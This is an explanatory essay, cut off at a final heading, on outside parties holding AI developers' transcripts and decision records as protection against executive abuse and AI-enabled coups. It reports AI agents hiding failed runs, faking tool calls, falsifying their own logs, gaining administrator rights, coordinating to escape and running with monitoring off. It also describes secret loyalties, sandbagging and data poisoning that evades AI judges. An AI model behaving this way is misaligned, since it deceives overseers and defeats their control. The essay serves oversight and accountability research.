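# Outside parties holding AI developers' internal logs

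## What it means for an outsider to hold a developer's records

Companies that build advanced AI produce many written records of their work, including staff debates over decisions, approvals, test results and logs of what their AI systems did. The companies hold almost all of these records themselves, and their leaders decide how long to keep them. Some proposals would have an independent organisation keep a second copy, so that no leader could misuse the technology and then destroy the evidence.

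The developers in question train the most advanced AI models and use them internally before releasing them, or without releasing them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most capable future systems to run first inside the companies that built them. While a model is used only internally, the company's own files may be the only evidence of what anyone did with it.

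Suppose that in March an engineer at a developer writes to an executive that an unreleased model has twice hidden failed runs from the company's monitoring. The engineer asks for a two-week delay before the model takes over the company's computing cluster. The executive replies "noted" and goes ahead that evening. A year later the model turns out to have done serious damage, and the board asks who knew. The executive says that nobody objected. The engineer remembers asking for the delay, but the only copy of the messages was on servers that the executive controls, and somebody has since shortened how long those servers keep old messages, so the board has only one person's word against another's.

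A record holder is an outside party that keeps copies of an AI developer's transcripts and decision records. A transcript is the stored text of an AI system's work session, including the instructions the system received, its actions, and its reasoning where the developer keeps it. A decision record is a written account of who decided what, on what evidence, who objected, and what happened afterward.

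Systems that log their work accumulate transcripts quickly. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts this year and found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Decision records are scarcer because somebody has to write them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the developer to write the entry before it acts, with the executive's name next to the overridden warning. An objection logged afterwards shows that somebody heard the dissent, but not that it could have changed anything.

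In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Transcripts record what the agents did, but the choices people made around the incident belong in decision records. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with nonprofit control of OpenAI, lists such choices: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do on finding that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume.

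### Four separate jobs

Keeping records is a narrower job than most of the work outsiders now do at AI developers, and public discussion tends to conflate the two.

| Job | What the outside party does | What it could have done in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Receives copies as the developer makes them, and preserves them | Produced the engineer's warning, or proof that a message had existed |
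| Evaluating models | Tests what a model can do and how it behaves | Caught the model hiding failed runs |
| Auditing the company | Checks the company's claims and practices against a standard | Found that executives may override warnings without giving reasons |
| Regulating | Sets binding rules and enforces them | Forbidden the handover, or punished it later |

The best-known evaluator is the nonprofit METR, whose own list of its work up to November 2026 includes tests of new models before release, reviews of developers' risk reports, and attempts to defeat the systems with which OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their agents. The list does not include keeping a developer's records. But an evaluator does accumulate sensitive files of its own. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) describes transcripts from its tests of unreleased models, which only the researchers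 on that evaluation may see, and codenames that hide which developer made each model. The transcripts are records of METR's experiments, so they would not include the engineer's message to the executive.

Auditing has a wider scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor looks at the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. The auditor should therefore see governance records, the allocation of computing power and the inside of the models, and should interview staff. The paper grades audits into four levels of assurance. At the top level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not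 yet technically or organisationally feasible. One obstacle, which the invented case illustrates, is that an auditor who asks for governance records has to trust that the company still has them all and has not rewritten any. A copy held outside the company would remove part of that problem, though someone other than its holder would still carry out the audit.

A regulator can compel a developer to act or forbid it from acting. Evaluators today can look and warn, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, but cannot stop anything. A pure record holder does even less, since it need not form a view of what it stores. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that combines these roles. It would read every decision record in full, keep the underlying evidence and the names of those who objected, and have authority to halt the developer. Such a supervisor might prevent damage by acting on an engineer's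 warning in time, whereas an archive only helps investigators afterwards. But it would also have the company's secrets and power over its business. If the aim is to guard against abuse by whoever is in charge, the supervisor is one more party to guard against, which is a good reason to keep the archive separate until somebody can check the supervisor too.

### Visiting and holding

An outsider who visits a developer sees only the records the developer provides. After the Hugging Face break-in, three investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they noted gaps, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196.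 OpenAI attested that these were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to the contrary.

According to METR, OpenAI was forthcoming, and the larger set of records led the investigators to revise their report substantially. The executive in the invented case would not have looked for a second batch.

The value of an outside copy depends on when it was made as well as on the developer's goodwill. The investigators had a July 20 copy of the message board that the agents had used to coordinate. By then, agents had obtained administrator rights on the machines that stored the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered it but could not rule it out. A copy of each message, made when it was posted and stored elsewhere, would have shown whether they had.

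Visits also end, and they come with conditions. OpenAI's recent pilots with outside assessors run for weeks or months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. Under the terms it describes, one assessor, Apollo Research, may not publish information that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the engineer told an assessor working under those terms about the warning after the messages were gone, and the company declined to attest to it, the assessor would have no document to point to and could report little more than that the company declined. The conversation may not be private either. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the measures under discussion this autumn included having a developer's employees watch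 the outside teams at work.

A record holder avoids most of these problems because it has its own copy, made at the time. It does not have to ask for the March messages a year later, and nobody at the company can withdraw them.

What an outsider holds still depends on what the developer sends. If the executive had answered the warning in person, there would be no reply to copy, and a developer could leave a whole messaging channel out of the feed. Outside custody keeps the developer from choosing among the records after trouble starts, but the developer can still choose what gets recorded and sent in the first place.

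### Three strengths of custody

"Holding the records" can mean three quite different things, and a developer that agrees to one has not agreed to the others.

In the weakest form, the outsider holds only fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, but the code by itself does not reveal the text. If the engineer had saved the warning, the record holder could confirm that it matched the message that existed in March. If every copy had gone, the holder could show only that a record was missing. Fingerprints make storage tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect a change or deletion, but they cannot restore what was lost. The developer reveals almost nothing by sharing them, so it has few grounds for refusing.

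Sealed custody goes further by giving the outsider the whole record in encrypted form, which the outsider cannot read alone. The text then survives whatever happens on the company's servers. But an executive who has the only key can make the record unreadable by destroying the key, so somebody else must be able to take part in opening it. This usually happens after a trigger, an event that the parties agreed on in advance. One obvious trigger is serious damage of the kind that led the board to ask its question. The outsider still cannot raise an alarm in March, because nobody outside the company has read the warning.

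With readable custody, the outsider can open the files at will. It could notice within days that an executive had overridden a warning about a model hiding its failures, if it looked in the right place among a very large number of files. But the developer's trade secrets, and whatever its staff wrote about one another, are then also stored in a second place that somebody can break into. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. An archive with the readable internal files of several rival developers would be a far more attractive target. Its staff would also know more about the industry than anyone else in it, which would give them a kind of power even if no files leaked.

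Of the three arrangements, sealed custody is the weakest that would have settled the board's question. Combining them is probably sensible. The outsider could hold fingerprints for the bulk of the transcripts, sealed copies of the decision records, and a readable index showing which decisions have a record.

### The position in December 2026

AI developers have announced deals that give outside parties access, but none has publicly announced that an outside party keeps a lasting copy of its internal transcripts and decision records in any of these three forms.

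Anthropic's October agreement with METR goes furthest. It places six METR employees inside the company as embedded evaluators, outsiders with some of the access that employees have. They have company hardware, office space and the use of internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The announced terms cover what the six may see and publish, but include nothing about METR keeping copies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

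OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and documentation, and may talk with staff, as each evaluation requires. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. The announced terms don't provide for an outside party to keep a lasting copy.

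Earlier and broader exercises followed the same pattern. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Evaluators have not been pressing for custody either. After the Hugging Face incident, METR set out what a proper outside investigation would need. The requirements in The Decoder's summary include complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved, all of which are forms of access after the event.

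Some developers protect certain logs internally. Anthropic's support page on retained customer data describes a log of every time staff open that data, which these reviewers "cannot suppress or modify". The data itself is normally deleted after 30 days. This log concerns customers' data and constrains the reviewers, but constraining the people they work for is a separate problem. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of research on how a small group could use AI to seize power, calls for protection that is "robust against senior executives", and a log kept on the company's own servers does not obviously meet that standard.

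Official pressure also stops short of giving outsiders custody of developers' records. At the White House this autumn, the large developers committed to independent external auditors, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. On December 3, US attorney general Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memo to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its AI, and of what the AI did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo creates no new legal obligations and prescribes no recordkeeping procedure. The memo gives developers a reason to keep better records but would leave those records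 in their hands.

A private custody deal could still exist. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually give outsiders access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

Whoever sets up the first such archive will have to decide which abuses it should expose, because that determines what the developer must record and copy. They will then have to choose a holder, find somebody to pay it, and establish a legal basis that survives if the company changes its mind. They will also need a way to show that nobody has altered the records or left some out, rules on who may open them and when, and a method for finding one override among thousands of sessions. The hardest problem may be the holder itself, because an organisation that keeps every leading developer's secrets could use them for its own purposes, and somebody has to be able to catch it if it does.

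## Which abuses the records are meant to expose

An archive meant to expose every kind of misconduct would have to hold nearly everything, so its designers need some idea of what they are looking for. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give one of the most detailed accounts of what could go wrong in their report on AI-enabled coups, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation. They think even established democracies are at risk, and that leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup. They worry about AI systems that would surpass the best human experts at skills such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

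### Three routes to power

Anyone who seizes power today needs many helpers, and some of them may refuse or tell others. An AI workforce that obeys one leader removes that obstacle. A Forethought report calls this singular loyalty, which need not be secret. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management overrules them, saying that limits would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out legal orders that could later make a coup possible.

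The transcripts from such a company would look ordinary, since they would show a system doing what its boss asked. An investigator could find more telling evidence in the decision records, such as the engineers' objection and management's reply. Successive versions of the model spec or constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, would show what changed afterwards.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI model, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought thinks company leaders pose the greatest risk. A chief executive could tell an AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would then build it into their successors, and so on until a country's army was running on models with the loyalty. An investigator could search the logs for the instruction, the code and data used to carry it out,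 and whoever approved the finished model.

Training data may reveal a secret loyalty better than questioning the model does. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of three sizes to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out. Lamerton and Roger then questioned them using five standard techniques, none of which found anything unless the questioner knew which politician to ask about. Even with the name, the best technique succeeded only 17% of the time. Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model rated random samples for how worrying they looked, and it could pick out the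 planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms.

Those planted examples were blatant, however. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples get past an AI judge even when it is given an exact description of how the attack works. An archive of training data would be little help against such an attack until detection improved, and the best evidence would be the instruction to carry it out. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to log every change to the training data and record who approved each deployment and after what tests. Fingerprints of the model at each stage would show whether somebody had swapped it for another.

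Forethought also worries about exclusive access, where a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else. Executives could restrict the best models to themselves in the name of security and direct extra computing power to their own projects. If a model were secretly loyal to them, they could tell it to underperform on tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

Here the evidence is the pattern of who ran which model, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson said that people worried about coups should focus less on AI systems running without permission and more on what authorised users do with computing power. An executive who set thousands of copies of an unreleased model to work on political strategy would appear in the log as an authorised user running a large workload.

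The routes can also combine. An openly obedient AI workforce could insert secret loyalties without any human employee noticing. The decision to make the workforce obedient may then have been the last chance for anyone to object, so it is worth recording even though it was legal.

### What Forethought would log

Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty, and it wants the developer to log internal use and review the logs for signs of such attempts. Refusals alone would be imprecise, because researchers who study secret loyalties have to build some, and a model often can't tell their requests from an attacker's. Forethought therefore suggests allowing ambiguous work by default, logging it, and afterwards comparing it with the official duties of the person who asked. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need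 approval from more people and a closer review.

Reviewers would also have to look across sessions, because some misuse closely resembles lawful activity, such as lobbying, and is recognisable only as a pattern. The report suggests letting staff use models without safety guardrails only through an interface that logs what they do, or only with several people's permission. It says auditors should ideally have the detailed history of changes to the code behind the training data. It also raises the possibility of logging researchers' own machines and the reasoning of AI systems that help to build new models.

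Forethought proposes that developers tell trusted outsiders who is using AI in high-stakes areas such as AI research and the military, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. Developers would also publish a redacted version of this information. The outsiders would include government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors would need deep enough access to check that the information is accurate and the redactions are fair.

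Sharing information about use doesn't go as far as giving an outsider the logs to keep, so the case for an outside copy depends on the demand for protection against senior executives.

### Why the company's own log is weak evidence

Most security systems assume that senior leaders are trustworthy. Banerjee and Aarne point out that these leaders can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would question it. Forethought thinks a chief executive could demand unmonitored access on the grounds that it improves productivity or reduces legal liability. It also thinks employees would find this hard to prevent. The executive would then have no need to delete records, because the log would not contain any of that use.

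Even when a log exists, a company can delete it without looking suspicious. *The Documentation Paradox* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, advises companies to purge transcripts and prompt logs on a fixed cycle unless a legal hold (a duty to preserve evidence for a dispute or investigation) applies. It also advises turning AI notetaking off by default in legal, board and personnel settings, and recording what the company decided to discard. This is ordinary housekeeping, but an executive who wants a conversation to disappear may only have to wait, and an investigator who finds it gone can infer very little.

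Internal review is also a problem, because human reviewers work for the person they would be reviewing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading developers. Other AI systems check the rest, and these may share the agents' blind spots or even collude with them. If the monitor and the agent came from the same compromised model, a clean review would not show that the agent had behaved properly. In the AXRP interview, Davidson proposes having separately developed models from different companies audit each other. An outside holder with readable files could run a rival's model over the transcripts, which a developer is unlikely to arrange for itself.

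An outside copy of the logs would not reveal access that nobody logged. The post *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* urges developers to adopt "zero-trust governance" for access to their training systems, "including for executives". Under such a rule, nobody's rank exempts them from checks. If a developer does grant exemptions, it could at least record each one separately and send the record to the outside party before the exemption begins. An investigator would then know that there was a gap in the logs, who asked for it and what reason they gave.

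### Watching the people who give the orders

A complete archive would be too large for people to read in full. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people read about 50. Dave Banerjee argued in 2026 that, at least for secret loyalties, defenders don't need to review most of the transcripts.

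The argument starts from the claim that installing a sophisticated loyalty, which has to survive any later training, is probably too hard for a lone researcher. In an earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee argued that an attacker would wait until AI systems could do the work, for example by instilling loyalties in their successors. The attacker would then assign the job to an automated researcher, and sending that message is the only step a human has to take. The message must be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to direct the work, so the attacker probably can't disguise it easily. People will still be able to read such messages even if they may eventually be unable to follow what superhuman systems write.

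Banerjee adds that there are few suspects. The most plausible beneficiaries of a loyalty number perhaps 25, mainly senior officials of major states and the heads of AI companies. Counting every insider who can reach the training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. An attacker would also want to know whether the loyalty had taken hold, and testing it could leave further messages in the transcripts.

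This argument is very convenient for a record holder, which could keep the AI systems' output sealed and read only the much smaller human side. But an attacker could get around such a reader in several ways.

The wording of a request may not show whether it is part of an attack. A safety team that wanted to repeat Lamerton and Roger's experiment would have to ask for a model that is secretly loyal to a politician, in much the same terms as an attacker. The two requests differ in the requester's job and what happens to the model afterwards, and neither is in the message. An attacker could also split the work into routine-looking pieces, with one session preparing some conversations about politics and another adjusting how the training code weighs them.

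The idea for an abuse can also come from the AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a national AI project fears losing control of the technology, and an AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to that person. The human might write only a worried question and an approval, so a reader would also need the AI's message to understand the conversation.

An executive could also avoid the record by asking a trusted engineer in person, who could type the request with a cover story. The archive would then implicate only the engineer, though investigators would at least have somebody to question. Once one generation of models is loyal, it can make the next one loyal with little or no further instruction. The only incriminating message may therefore be years old by the time anyone suspects anything, and a company that purges its prompt logs on a fixed cycle would have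 deleted it long before.

Models can also run outside the logged systems. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's account of its monitoring covers only its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI reports monitoring its models in "most" settings. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with the monitoring switched off. Records of computing use offer a cross-check, because many hours of chip time without matching transcripts would need explaining. This check might catch a large training run but would probably miss a small one. Lamerton and Roger needed only about 60,000 example conversations and a method that takes little computing power because it trains a small add-on to an existing model.

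Some attackers never send the developer's AI a message. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to tamper with AI models, and a state can plant poisoned text on the public internet and wait for a developer to collect it. They cite research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models of various sizes a basic backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Only a record of where the training data came from would help expose this kind of attack.

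The human messages in the transcripts are a sensible place to start looking for abuses, particularly attacks from inside the company, but they are too narrow to be the only thing the record holder keeps.

### Abuses short of a coup

Most of the abuses an archive exposed would probably be less dramatic than a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10% and called the number "very made up". But Davidson thinks company leaders will quite likely use their control of AI to gain a bit more power for themselves. The Forethought report says that somebody who seizes power may well have started with more modest aims. Small abuses are therefore worth exposing for the harm they do and because some may be early steps towards something worse.

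Davidson gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and says Musk was openly altering its standing instructions so that it would promote political views Musk liked. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether somebody ordered such behaviour or training produced it by accident. A dated record of each change to the model's instructions and training, naming whoever asked for it, could show which it was.

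An overridden warning, like the engineer's in the invented case, is about the simplest abuse to document. The investigator needs the warning, the reply and the time of each. A false denial afterwards is misconduct, but the override alone isn't, since executives sometimes have good reasons to go ahead.

Misleading a board or a regulator is harder to prove, because somebody has to compare what the company said with what its staff knew at the time. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what powerful leaders do without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road, much as a model might hide its abilities from evaluators.

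Outsiders who are given access may still be unable to tell whether abuse has occurred. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of a developer so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was also dropped partway through. There may have been good reasons for both, but readers have to take that on trust. A preserved copy of the records would let a later investigator check.

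Quiet changes to safety rules are harder to spot, since each change may look minor. Suppose a company's rules forbid using a model internally once it exceeds a certain score on a hacking test. A model exceeds that score on Monday, and somebody raises the limit on Tuesday. The new limit may be defensible, but a board would want to know that it was raised after the model exceeded the old one, and a document with only the current rule would not show that. Pistillo and colleagues count weakening the oversight of AI agents among the decisions whose effects could be severe or hard to reverse. They want companies to list the decisions that only humans may make, and to describe every case in which an AI agent made one anyway.

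That list may become important soon. People still make the major go/no-go decisions at the leading developers, so somebody can usually explain them. But Claude models led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising and approving the results. As AI systems take over more of the choices, fewer of the interesting entries will come from people.

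### How soon somebody has to read

A record can discourage people from attempting an abuse, reveal an attempt while others can still stop it, or prove afterwards what happened. An archive that is good at one of these may be poor at another.

For the records to deter abuse, would-be offenders must believe that the copy will survive and that somebody will eventually open it, though nobody has to read it promptly. Banerjee adds that getting caught must have serious consequences, such as dismissal, prosecution and exclusion from every leading AI company. Forethought hopes that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, even imperfect safeguards could put them off.

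However, the threat of a later inquiry should deter an executive who is tempted to mislead the board much more than one who is planning a coup and expects to be running the country by then. For the gravest abuses, the archive has to help with detection, so someone has to read at least part of it while events are still under way.

| Abuse | When somebody has to read the record |
|---|---|
| An AI-assisted cyberattack, or anything else that is over in hours | Within minutes, which in practice means monitors inside the developer |
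| An overridden warning about an imminent danger | Within hours, if anyone outside has the power to intervene |
| Unmonitored access for an executive | Within days of the exemption |
| A secret loyalty in a model still in training | Before the model goes into use or helps to train its successor |
| A quiet change to safety rules | Before the next decision that relies on the new rule |
| A false statement to a board or regulator | Before they act on it, or later for proof |

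An outside reader is unlikely to act in time to stop a fast-moving system. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours before anybody stopped it. An outsider who received copies of the logs overnight would have learned of it the next day.

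The number of flagged records also slows review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if one incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. Staff would no doubt work faster in an emergency, but an outside organisation with only a few readers would have the same problem.

Secret loyalties leave more time for detection. Training a large model usually takes months, and the worst harm comes later, when the model is working in an important institution or building other models. Banerjee thinks the best time for an attacker to add a loyalty is the end of training, because no further training will wear it away. A record holder with few people to read the records could therefore concentrate on the last changes before a model's release, although developers now also keep training their models after release.

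In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that developers deposit copies of their models in a secure place outside their control. This would prevent a company from deleting a compromised model, and experts could test it years later with techniques that don't exist yet. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a company might deposit a different model from the one it was running. Davidson replied that fingerprints could show whether the two matched, provided the company took the fingerprint from the model in use.

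Forethought warns that reviewing logs afterwards helps significantly only where an attacker needs many bad responses from a model. In a military system, one bad response might be enough for a catastrophe, so Forethought wants AI kept out of military use until it is far more robust than it was in early 2025.

The report also acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards while seizing power. It predicts that government oversight and contract terms would last longer because no leader can cancel them alone. An archive that depends on the developer's goodwill would be among the easier safeguards to remove. But if copies suddenly stopped arriving, the record holder would know that something had changed, which would be a useful warning if the holder had someone to report it to.

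## What to record

An investigator studying how somebody misused a model will need several kinds of record, because each leaves gaps. For example, a transcript contains the instruction the model received, but the investigator would need board minutes to learn about the meeting where somebody decided to give it. Those minutes wouldn't include what the model did next.

| Class of record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
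|---|---|---|
| Human instructions to AI systems | Who asked for what, in which words, and when | Spoken orders, and the real purpose behind a cover story |
| Agents' actions | Which tools an agent used, what it changed, and what came back | Often, the reason for the action |
| Changes to training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) | When a model's behaviour could have changed, and who made the change | Whether the change did harm, if the data look ordinary |
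| Allocation of computing power | Large projects, including any with no matching transcripts | Small jobs, and what a project was really for |
| Access permissions | Who could have done something, and who lifted a restriction | Whether they did it |
| Safety sign-offs | Which tests people relied on, and which warnings they overrode | Informal pressure on whoever signed |
| Board papers | What directors had in writing when they voted | What executives told them in conversation |

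Suppose the computing log shows thousands of chips running for nine days on a project labelled "evaluation", the access list shows that an executive had exempted the project from monitoring, and there is no safety sign-off. These records would not prove misuse, but an investigator would know whom to question.

Drafts of board papers matter as well as the version that directors received. If a passage about a model hiding failed runs appears in a draft but not in the final version, the document's history should show who deleted it.

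### Logs of what AI systems did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from an accident and identifies the records that would explain it. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, a web page may have contained hidden instructions, the agent may have misread an ordinary request, or a recent change in training may have made such mistakes more likely. The user's request alone wouldn't show which of these happened.

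They therefore want developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. These include the standing instructions, the user's request, any web pages or files the agent read, its reasoning, its replies and its actions, all with times and identifiers. For each tool, developers should record what the agent tried to do, how it got access, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after. For each new model version, they should log changes to the training data, feedback, training methods and surrounding software. Investigators may also want to rerun the incident, which requires the exact model version and settings.

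Ezell and colleagues suggest replacing users' names with anonymous identifiers, which makes sense when the users are customers. But in an archive meant to expose insiders, the user may be the suspect, so somebody must be able to recover the name. The developer could replace names with codes and deposit the list matching codes to names under a separate seal.

An agent's reasoning is worth keeping, since models have sometimes reasoned openly about cheating on a test before doing it. But as Ezell and colleagues note, the stated reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action, and penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can train it to hide the cheating. Investigators should use the reasoning for leads and check it against the agent's actions.

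An agent's account of its actions can be false. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, cite an independent review of this summer's OpenAI incident that found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that agents falsified their own activity logs. Their rule is that the system monitoring an agent, never the agent itself, writes the record of the agent's actions.

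Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software vendor JFrog, describe one way to apply that rule. A program outside the agent's reach captures each prompt, tool call and reply as it happens. When the work ends in a change to the company's code, the program signs a statement that links the change to every session that contributed to it and names an accountable owner. The statement can also name any human reviewers. The session log has separate fields for the model requested and the model that actually ran, which could reveal an unannounced substitution. Kainan and Hershman don't report using this design, and they acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or true.

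### The decision record, stage by stage

The decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose has five parts:

1. **Evidence:** who supplied it.
2. **Challenge:** who objected beforehand, and what they said.
3. **Decision:** who decided.
4. **Reversibility:** whether anyone could still stop the action and undo it.
5. **Outcome:** what happened afterwards.

The developer completes every part of the entry except the outcome before it acts. The owner of the decision must be a person, not a committee, and senior enough to have real authority over it. At least one challenge should come from somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. The entry states whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge.

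The proposed supervisor sees everything, but the public gets only a summary showing that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anybody challenged it, and what happened. The summary leaves out the evidence, and it leaves out challengers' names so that junior staff can object more safely. The developer may withhold other details for a stated reason and period, but it may never conceal that the record exists.

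Suppose the executive in the invented case had worked under these rules. The entry might have looked like this, with invented names.

| Stage | Full record | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Filed 12 March, 16:40, for action at 18:00. An unreleased model will schedule all jobs on the main computing cluster, without a person approving each one. | Filed 12 March, before the action. Concerns internal use of an unreleased model. |
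| Evidence | Ruth Adler, evaluation team: the model handled 412 of 420 test jobs correctly. Paul Dunn, monitoring team: on 10 and 11 March it reported success after a run had failed. Cause unknown. Not yet tested on live jobs. | Withheld for 12 months because it describes a weakness in monitoring. |
| Challenge | Jonas Lind, engineer, 12 March, 09:15: "The model has hidden two failed runs and we don't know why. Give us two weeks to find out." Lind's pay does not depend on the launch. Status: overridden. | One challenge, made before the decision. Overridden. |
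| Decision | Carol Webb, head of research, approves. Reply to Lind: both failures were in low-priority jobs, and waiting would delay the next training run by two weeks. Staff will check one job report in 20. | Approved by Carol Webb. |
| Reversibility | Operations staff can cut off the model's access in seven minutes (tested 11 March). They cannot restore data more than 24 hours after the model deletes it. | Not included. |
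| Outcome | 26 March: 31,000 jobs run and 1,550 reports checked. One more failed run reported as a success. Webb keeps the model in place and raises checks to one report in five. Lind maintains the objection. | Model still in use after a review found one further fault. |

From this entry, the board would know whether anybody objected and could judge whether Webb's answer was good enough. If the entry identified the sessions, the board could check the claim about low-priority jobs against the transcripts. It could also estimate from the one fault in 1,550 checked reports that there are about 20 among all 31,000, although a single case is weak evidence for any estimate.

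The entry met the rule on timing by only 80 minutes, which gave an outsider too little time to react. A minimum interval between entry and action would help when a decision can wait. For urgent actions such as stopping a dangerous model, the rules should let staff act first and file the entry the same day, marked as late.

If damage followed, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge how Webb decided, by checking whether Webb disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. Judging only the result would push people towards whatever was easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

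The summary hides Lind's name from the public, but Webb knows who objected and colleagues could probably guess. Lind therefore also needs a rule against punishing objectors. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the rule on Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can stop production and nobody may punish them for it. An archive would make the rule easier to enforce if it also recorded later changes to Lind's duties and access.

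### Which decisions need an entry

Perhaps hundreds of smaller decisions precede a model's release, and some of them may make the release hard to avoid. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the log to include these decisions too, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Recording every small choice would overwhelm the staff, so the developer needs a list of events that require an entry.

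Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluator Apollo Research, suggest several such events in their proposals for governing internal deployment. They want developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, including the ability to pursue hidden goals, before staff start using it. A usage policy would then set out which people and AI systems may use the model, and for what. A board, supported by a technical team, would make the final decision on internal deployment.

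Under such a scheme, a developer could require an entry whenever a model crosses a danger threshold, someone gains higher-level access, or the board approves a deployment. Stix and colleagues also want a system card ready when internal use begins. A system card describes what a model can do and what safety work the developer has done on it, so it could supply much of the evidence for the entry.

They also call for system logs that staff can check against the usage policy, and for careful bookkeeping so that auditors can trace what happened. In April 2025 they noted that companies did not appear to be monitoring internal use at all. Anthropic and OpenAI now monitor much of it, so some of the data for these records already exists.

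### A register of running agents

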